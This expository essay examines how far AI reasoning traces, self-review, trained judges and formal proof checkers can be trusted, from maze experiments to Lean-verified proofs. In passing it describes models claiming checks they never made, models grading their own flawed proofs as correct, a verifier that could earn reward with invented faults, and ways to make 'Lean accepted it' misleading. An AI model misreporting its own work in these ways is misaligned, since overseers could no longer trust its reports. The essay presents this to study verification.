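Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell five steps from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm always explores the lowest-scoring cell next. It prints a line with the coordinates and both numbers whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. Each line has an exact meaning, so a program can find every invalid step in a model's trace.

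The researchers trained small networks of half a billion parameters from scratch on different versions of the data. One version contained only mazes and solutions. Another added the correct A* trace for each maze. A third swapped the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

Leaving out the traces made the models significantly worse at finding a path, but models trained on swapped traces solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct ones, and did better on kinds of maze not in the training data. Even the models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by a valid path.

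After further training with rewards for correct paths, the models solved more mazes, but their traces did not consistently become more valid and sometimes became less valid. The length of a trace also had little to do with how much computation the maze required, which is evidence against the popular idea that a model writes more because it is thinking harder.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, tentatively attributes the benefit to a consistent pattern that the model can fit, regardless of what the pattern means to a human reader.

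This is strong evidence that intermediate text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the maze networks had not learned any human language and only solved one sort of puzzle. The swapping also happened in the training data, so a network that saw only irrelevant traces had to learn to do without their content. Its success shows that the content isn't necessary for this task, but not that a network trained on correct traces ignores their content. Testing that would require altering a trace while the model was still writing it and seeing whether the path changed.

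Some problems also need more consecutive steps than a network can carry out before it produces its next token. The model then has to store intermediate results, and its own text is the natural place for them. I therefore expect written steps to matter more in a long calculation than in a short factual answer, but the maze experiments don't settle this.

### Stating a rule without testing it

Even when a model acts on the reasoning it writes, that reasoning can still be unsupported if it depends on a rule the model never tested. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) looked for this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players have to learn without being told the rules or the goal. The study used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On each turn, the model wrote reasoning and a Python program that could inspect the record of the game or make moves.

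In the game LS20, the player has to make a key match a figure at the goal. Stepping on a white plus turns the key. In one session, a person stepped on the plus, saw the key match, and then stepped on it again, which undid the match but showed what the plus does. The model noticed a flash when the key matched, described the plus as something it had collected, and headed for the goal. The goal opened, but it would have opened under either explanation, so the model couldn't tell from this which was right. Nine replies later it corrected itself, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected".

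Half of the 18 human players turned the key again before first entering the goal. The researchers' earlier system did so in one of four full-length plays. Aioanei and colleagues call this habit of returning to an unexplained event "momentum", and suggest that people may do it out of a drive to understand, though they say the recordings can't establish a motive.

In another play, a model printed seventeen measurements of a bar that shows how many moves are left. Eight suggested that each move used up four cells of the bar, and three contradicted this. The model built the rule into a route-planning program anyway, without testing it. The program calculated that a 45-move plan would leave eight cells to spare, but the game ended at move 22. The model stated its reasoning explicitly and used it, but ignored the measurements that contradicted it.

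To find out how common this is, the researchers examined 50 plays that had got stuck on a level. In all 50, the player stated a candidate rule. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, tested part of it in 25, and didn't test it at all in 14. These counts are uncertain. AI agents with access to each game's source code did the reading, and when agents reread 32 of the plays without seeing the first verdicts, they found a test in 21, compared with 8 the first time. Agreement between the two readings was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the plays were also failures, so they don't show how often successful plays include a test.

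A simpler count supports the same conclusion. Across 100 published plays, the model wrote 9,170 different programs. Only 145 of these contained a function to predict the next state of the game, and only six compared the predictions with what happened. The model may have made some comparisons elsewhere, but it rarely made them in code.

Telling the model to check did not help. The researchers returned to five situations in which it had made a mistake, sampled its next response many times, and counted how often its next step matched that of a successful play.

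| What the model received | Next step agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 41 of 160 (26%) |
| Five sentences of advice to check | 18 of 80 (23%) |
| A note stating the fact it had missed | 54 of 80 (68%) |

So the model could use the fact when it had it, but an instruction to check didn't lead it to find the fact.

Aioanei and colleagues then had the model rewrite 736 of its replies to include a test of its rule or its expectations, and trained it on the rewritten replies. On 30 new games, the share of replies stating a rule that also compared it with the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of completed levels fell from 141 to 55.

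The games had a time limit, and the model's replies had also become more than three times as long, so the time spent on checks may have outweighed their benefit. Every training example contained a check, and none showed the model when to skip one. Each model played each game only once, and other behaviour also changed, so we can't say that checking caused the decline.

A second figure suggests that the model learned the form of checking better than the substance. The researchers had also wanted it to respond to surprises by comparing what it expected with what it saw and working out which explanation fitted. The share it handled this way rose only from about 5% (4 of 75) to 7% (42 of 597).

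This was one fairly small model that had to run on a single graphics card, and stronger models may well test their rules more often. But the distinction applies to any model. A model can easily write "I have verified this" without verifying anything, and a check is useful only if it could have come out differently.

### How much to read into a trace

A persuasive trace is weak evidence of reasoning, because models can also write one without reasoning. Suppose half of a model's answers rest on steps that support them, and its written reasoning looks persuasive for 95% of those answers and 85% of the others. Seeing a persuasive trace then raises the chance that an answer is well supported from 50% to about 53%. An error in the trace can be more informative, since it at least shows that the written argument fails, but the maze models often reached the goal after writing a trace with errors.

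A missing trace is weak evidence in the other direction. Claude's parallel calculations produce sums without any written working.

One bad transcript doesn't show that a model can't do a task. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays at a point before the failure and let the model continue ten times from each, with no help. The model completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts.

Better evidence comes from changing the question in a way that should change the answer. If the legal assistant calculates the debt from the contract, raising the interest rate from 5% to 6% should change its answer from $11,576.25 to $11,910.16. An assistant that has only learned what such answers look like might produce any nearby figure, with working that looks just as good.

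## Can a language model check its own answers?

The simplest way to check a language model's answer is to ask the same model whether it is right. This could work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication is enough to confirm that 89 and 97 work. Mathematicians can also find a gap in a proof without having a correct proof.

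For recalled facts, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. To check whether Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, a model must have learned his birthday, in which case it could have given the right date. The same errors also affect both the answer and the check. If a model's training text had credited *The Origin of Species* to Wallace, the model would answer "Wallace" and then mark that answer correct.

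### Asking the model to look again

The simplest procedure uses three prompts. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review included in the prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on the leading models of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before review and after two rounds of it.

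| Model | School maths problems | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Every score fell after the review. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that looked relevant, and asking for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

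Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's maths score rose to 84.3% this way, but the check relied on the answer key rather than the model's own judgment. Another study had put clearer instructions in the review prompt than in the original request, and review raised the score on its writing task from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the clear instructions in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

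These models are now obsolete. Developers have since trained models with rewards for correct final answers, and these newer models often recheck their working before they answer, so some self-correction now happens within a single response. But this training doesn't by itself make a model a good judge, because it rewards only the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often declare proofs with obvious logical flaws valid.

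### Voting and verification questions

A system can also use repeated answers without asking the model to judge any of them. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common final answer. Huang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-3.5's score on the school maths problems from 76.7% with one response to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. Two rounds of debate, in which three copies of the model read and criticize each other's answers, also took nine responses but scored only 83.0%. They concluded that debate had helped by bringing the copies into agreement, and that a simple vote did this better.

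Voting works when the right answer is also the model's most common one. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a question, and gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among nine samples then picks the right answer about 73% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote picks it about 27% of the time. Like a low temperature, voting makes the output more typical of the model. A system can still use the votes to abstain when the samples disagree, as they did about Kalai's birthday.

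Chain-of-verification is a procedure for longer factual answers, where there is no single result to count. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers each question separately, and then rewrites the draft to fit those answers. It should answer the questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it may repeat the draft's mistakes. For example, a draft list of scientists born in Vienna might include Sigmund Freud, who spent most of his life there. When asked only where Freud was born, the same model may well give the correct answer, Freiberg in Moravia. The procedure can catch slips of this kind, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

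### Judges trained for the job

Developers can also train a network to judge solutions. To train an outcome judge, they generate many solutions to problems with known answers, label each by whether its final answer is right, and train the network to predict the label. On a new problem, the generator writes many solutions and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. Because the labels ignore the steps, this kind of judge learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

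A step judge scores each step of a solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole solution has a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance of containing no error. A low score on a step also shows where the argument went wrong. But someone has to label individual steps to train such a judge, which takes far more work than comparing final answers.

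Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a single model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to judge them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the attempts. A rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematician's grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted grade and the actual one.

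The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low grade and justifying it with faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

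The model that wrote the proofs was still a poor judge of its own work. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-critique

A worthless proof scores 0 if the model rates it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore scores higher by admitting a fault than by hiding it, and higher still by fixing it.

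For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

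The model could usually identify real faults in its own proofs on the problems it didn't fully solve. This matters more for sobriety than the medals do, because a system can withhold a proof in which it has found a fault. The evidence that self-review improved the proofs round by round is weaker, since the researchers used their own verifier to grade those proofs.

So a model can learn to check its own proofs, but Huang and colleagues' result still holds in that the ability to judge came from outside, from mathematicians' grades. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human grading with repeated verdicts from the verifier and meta-verifier, but they had first trained both on human grades. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a proof rigorous, and many other subjects have no such standard.

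### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 630 of the 700 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. That makes 720 accepted answers, of which 87.5% are right. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones, then

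share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

How much the judge helps depends on a/b, the ratio of its chance of accepting a right answer to its chance of accepting a wrong one. Here the ratio is 3, so acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:3 to 7:1. The share of accepted answers that are right reaches 100% only if the judge never accepts a wrong one, as a formal proof checker is designed to do.

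Writing a new draft after each rejection doesn't raise this figure. If every draft has the same 70% chance of being right, 87.5% of accepted answers are right, whether the judge accepts the first draft or the fifth. Redrafting only lets the system answer more questions, because the judge accepts the first draft 72% of the time and one of the first three about 98% of the time.

Retrying can even make the released answers less accurate, because a model's errors usually cluster on certain questions. Suppose the model always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, and the judge evaluates each draft independently. With three attempts allowed, the system releases about 699 right answers and 197 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so only 78% of the released answers are right. With unlimited attempts, every wrong answer is eventually released, and the share that is right falls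 to 70%. Such a system needs to limit its retries and abstain when they run out.

Adding a second judge of the same quality helps if the two judges' mistakes are independent. The system then releases an answer only when both accept it.

| Check | Accepted answers that are right | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 70% | 100% |
| One judge | 87.5% | 72% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 95.5% | 59.4% |
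| Two judges that always agree | 87.5% | 72% |

Two copies of the same model fall between the last two rows. If the second judge accepts half, rather than 30%, of the wrong answers that the first accepted, and its verdicts on right answers remain independent, the share of right answers is 92.6%. Developers can reduce the overlap by using a different model as the judge or by giving the judge information that the generator didn't have.

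Repeated checks also increase the risk of false alarms. If DeepSeek's verifier had had a 10% chance of rejecting a correct proof on each independent reading, only about one correct proof in 850 would have passed all 64 readings. Requiring a proof to pass every reading is practical only if the verifier very rarely reports faults that don't exist. The meta-verifier was meant to prevent such false reports.

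### Looking for evidence against an action

Agents can get new information before acting by looking things up in the software they operate. They also have more reason to check, since a wrong payment is harder to take back than a wrong sentence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent does better by looking for evidence against its planned action than for evidence in favour. The procedure, called BlackSwan, is based on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can refute it.

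Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent finds the bill and the guest list on the invitation, then drafts payment requests to everyone on the list, including one guest who had cancelled by message. Checking that the bill and guest list exist and match the requests would not catch this mistake.

BlackSwan intercepts any action that would change something, and puts it through three stages:

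- **Expect.** The model predicts what the action will accomplish, for example that everyone who came to dinner will receive a request for an equal share.
- **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each to a part of the code it is about to run. The variable holding the guest list might include someone who didn't come.
- **Test.** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using what it has already seen or new actions that only read data. Here it could search the messages and find the cancellation.

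The model must finish listing its suspicions about an action before it tests any of them, and must then give a verdict on each one. The researchers borrowed this rule from the preregistration of scientific studies, because a model that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to dismiss. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the system withholds the action and the model drafts another.

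The main test was AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications. The table gives the percentage of the 417 tasks in AppWorld's harder set that agents completed using the open model Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning mode on or off.

| Method | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which acts without a check | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACE, which adds a handbook of strategies | 65.5 | 56.3 |
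| ACCORD, which looks for supporting evidence | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7 | 81.5 |

The ACCORD paper reports a higher figure for its method, 69.8%, but this is still well below BlackSwan's. BlackSwan also did better with reasoning off than any of the others did with reasoning on, so the benefit doesn't come only from longer reasoning.

Oh and colleagues then varied the two main parts of the design separately, with reasoning off. The model scored 81.6% when it wrote down possible errors before testing, and 76.0% when it wrote down the conditions that the action needed. When it did not write its list down, the two approaches scored 72.7% and 72.6% respectively. Looking for possible errors therefore helped only when the model had to write them down first. This may explain why Aioanei and colleagues saw no benefit from advising their game-playing model to check its assumptions, since the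 advice did not require it to name a possible error and look for it.

BlackSwan improved results with all three other models tested on AppWorld, and raised the success rate in a simulated online shop from 38.1% to 50.8%. The extra work made it cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as the unchecked agent on three of the four models. It can also get stuck when an instruction is ambiguous, because the same doubt comes up again with each new draft.

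The procedure falls short of sobriety because the action goes ahead even when the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. Oh and colleagues chose this because some doubts, such as whether a network will fail, can't be settled in advance. That is reasonable for many tasks, but before a large bank transfer a designer might prefer the agent to stop and ask. The model can also test only for problems it has already identified, so it will miss any others.

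### Judging when there is no answer key

For some questions, such as which of two research projects is worth doing, nobody has a right answer or a database to consult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make that choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the study. Four researchers, from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

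The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favored it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were within the range that guessing could produce.

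Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, but none of the other models tested this way improved consistently.

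Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, and their agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion and only for judgments made with strong confidence. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss their choices, and one of the study's authors accepted that a fairer comparison would be with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the projects, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

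A model can apparently be strong at other tasks without having this skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, which is too much to rank the models reliably.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts. Astra agreed less well with the experts on soundness, the quality a checker would most need to judge, though the experts also agreed least with each other on it. Astra had also generated the ideas, so any blind spot in them could also have affected its scores.

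Choosing among its own ideas seems to be especially hard for a model. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments and choose the best. It found no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the one they had written down first. Developers can sometimes avoid relying on such judgments. For example, Anthropic has built automated researchers that try to fix specific alignment failures, with an objective benchmark to test whether each fix works.

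### Why consistency is not truth

Without an answer key, a system can still check whether a model's answers fit together. Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so a contradiction reveals an error even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. Several methods train or prompt a model towards the most consistent set of answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these methods have matched the results of training on correct answers without using any.

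Qiu and colleagues argue that debate, training a model on its own labels, and a method called internal coherence maximization all pursue the same objective. They look for the set of answers that the model finds most probable as a whole. For answers a₁, a₂ and so on, the coherence of the set is

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

There are far too many possible sets of answers to compare directly. The algorithm starts with one answer to each question, then repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it from the model, given all the other current answers. After many repetitions, the answers gradually settle into a set in which each one is predictable from the rest.

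Favouring coherent answers can improve accuracy because a pretrained model has learned many true regularities, and a careless mistake is hard to predict from a set of mostly correct answers. In Qiu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, coherence was a better indicator of truthfulness than a language model acting as judge. They also prove that, among methods that favour answers with a short description, coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the pretrained model is the closest available match to the source of the data. Accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from that source, so if the source is consistently wrong, answers that repeat its errors count as accurate.

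Kalai's birthday shows how a consistent answer can be false. Suppose a model has to name the month and season of his birth. It gives July a probability of 30% and October 10%, and gives the season that matches the chosen month 95%. "July, summer" then has a joint probability of 28.5%, and "October, autumn" has 9.5%. If the model gives autumn a 1% chance after July, "July, autumn" has 0.3%. Optimizing for coherence removes this contradictory pair but leaves "July, summer" ranked above "October, autumn", although his birthday is in autumn. More questions about his star sign or the weather on the day he was born would only produce more answers that fit July.

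## What does a formal proof checker guarantee?

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so a system that has to be right needs a check from outside the model. For some kinds of output, an ordinary program can do this by testing each answer against fixed rules. If the program is sound, any answer it accepts obeys those rules, no matter how the model produced it.

### Propose, check, revise

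For example, in one planning puzzle, block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B sit on the table. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is to put A on B.

Suppose a model proposes the plan "pick up A, put A on B". A checker simulates the plan from the starting position and stops at the first step because C is on A. It returns that error, and the model revises the plan to "take C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, put A on B". Every step is now legal and the plan reaches the goal, so the checker accepts it.

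Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, described a general version of this loop with colleagues in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a candidate and a set of "critics" check it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each step is possible or a trip stays within budget. Soft critics assess things like style and convenience, and may themselves be language models. A controller puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every critic accepts the candidate or the system runs out of attempts. Only the hard critics provide a guarantee. Language models can help write the rules that hard critics apply, but people have to approve those rules.

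Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4 on its own solved only about a third of block-stacking problems. When an established plan checker called VAL returned its errors to the model for up to 15 rounds, the system solved 82%. The researchers also disguised the puzzle by replacing the names of its actions and conditions with unrelated words, which leaves the logic the same. The system solved only about 10% of these problems. Every plan that VAL accepted still worked, but the model failed to produce a valid plan for most of the disguised problems, even with the checker's feedback.

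Detailed feedback matters less than the example suggests. In a later study, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that simply asking the model again after each rejection kept most of the benefit. Much of the gain comes from making several attempts and reliably recognizing a good one.

Later results contradict the claim that language models can't plan. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles in the same group's tests and 52.8% of the disguised ones, with no checker. It solved only about 24% of the longer puzzles, which needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave the o1 model puzzles with no solution, it identified only 27% of them as unsolvable, and for 54% it produced a complete plan that could not work. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known conventional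 planning program, though GPT-5 also did worse when they disguised the names.

Better models therefore need fewer rounds, and they solve problems that the loop could not solve with GPT-4. But someone who sees only the model's plan still can't tell whether it is one of the failures unless they run a plan checker with a correct description of the blocks and the arm.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics suits this loop especially well, because mathematicians have already reduced its rules to a form that a computer can apply. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check. This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

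```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if two natural numbers, a and b, are each twice some number, then a + b is also twice some number. The symbol ∃ means "there is".

The remaining lines are the proof. The two `obtain` lines name the numbers that the statement assumes exist, k and m, so a = 2k and b = 2m. The next line gives k + m as the corresponding number for a + b, which leaves a + b = 2(k + m) to prove. The last line replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiplies out the right-hand side using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are now 2k + 2m, so the proof is complete.

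If a model had written `use k * m` instead, Lean would have reported an error at the last line. The right-hand side would be 2(km), which has no sum to multiply out, and the error message would show the equation where the proof failed. The model could then try again.

Commands such as `rw` are programs, some of them complicated, and may contain bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them being correct. They build a record of the proof with every step spelled out, and a separate program called the kernel checks it. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly a description of an object, and a proof is an object that fits the description. A proof of the theorem above, for instance, has to supply a number n for any given a and b, along with a proof that a + b = 2n. The kernel only has to confirm that the object has the right type. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Quanta Magazine's *The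 Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean translates what people write down to the axioms of mathematics.

De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stresses in the talk *Lean* that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently. A presentation by Lean (2026) adds that a disagreement between two independently written kernels about a proof exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

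An unreliable model takes more time and money to find a proof, but it doesn't make the proofs that a sound kernel accepts any less certain. If each attempt at a theorem independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the system has about a 99.3% chance of having found a proof after 5,000 attempts. A learned judge that accepted 1% of the failed attempts would have passed about 50 bad proofs by then, compared with about five good ones.

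According to a summary by The Brief (2026), the system described in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) solved nine open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem. The paper's abstract reports that a basic agent, which only alternated between writing and checking, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

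The guarantee covers only proofs that the checker accepts. If a system fails to find a proof, the statement may be false, the model may be unable to find a proof that exists, or the statement may be impossible to prove or disprove from the axioms. A sober system should therefore report that it found no proof, not that the statement is false.

### Famous problems

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

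Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean.

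Volunteers confirmed the proof within about a day, though nobody could have read that much code in that time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched the statement in Mathlib.

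Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. The export is inert, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have affected the checkers.

These precautions matter because "Lean accepted it" can mean several things. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give a warning but continue. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or prove a theorem whose statement doesn't match its impressive name. Someone therefore has to compare the statements and list the axioms that the proof uses, though both tasks are easy.

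Two weeks before the Riemann proof, the startup Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree.

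The result matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at its input than an ordinary computer needs.

PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had once blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he believed this proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it.

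Scientific American reports that OpenAI used Lean to certify its model's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes predict infinite speeds. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described how Claude took 11 days to formalize the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, in 13 million lines of checked Lean. The work didn't discover a new theorem, but it shows that translating a long human proof into Lean, once a project for many people over many years, can now take less than two weeks.

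### Proofs about compiled code

The same method works for software, because a program is also an exact object with exact rules. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and the startup Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

They started from fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass arbitrary data to a library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. Even billions of inputs are a negligible share of the possibilities, since the number of different files just under 64 MB in size has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover every possible input at once by showing what each instruction does to any data it might receive.

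EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

The proofs are about compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), a company's account of a similar project, explains that such proofs don't rely on the compiler to translate source code correctly, as proofs about source code do.

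According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. Human experts had earlier needed years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Claude's proof for a program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. Nobody will read most of these proofs, and nobody needs to if the proof checker's kernel is sound.

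Trying to prove that code has no bugs is also a good way to find them, because the proof can't be completed where the code is wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude repaired a library, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

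The guarantee has other limits. The proofs treat each program as a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, so they don't cover bugs that involve several threads or faulty hardware. Most laptops and servers use other chips, and the same library compiled for one of those is a different sequence of instructions. Leip's project is for the more common x86 processors.

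Proving that a program doesn't crash is also a weak guarantee, since a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Anthropic and Theorem went further in a few cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

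### The specification gap

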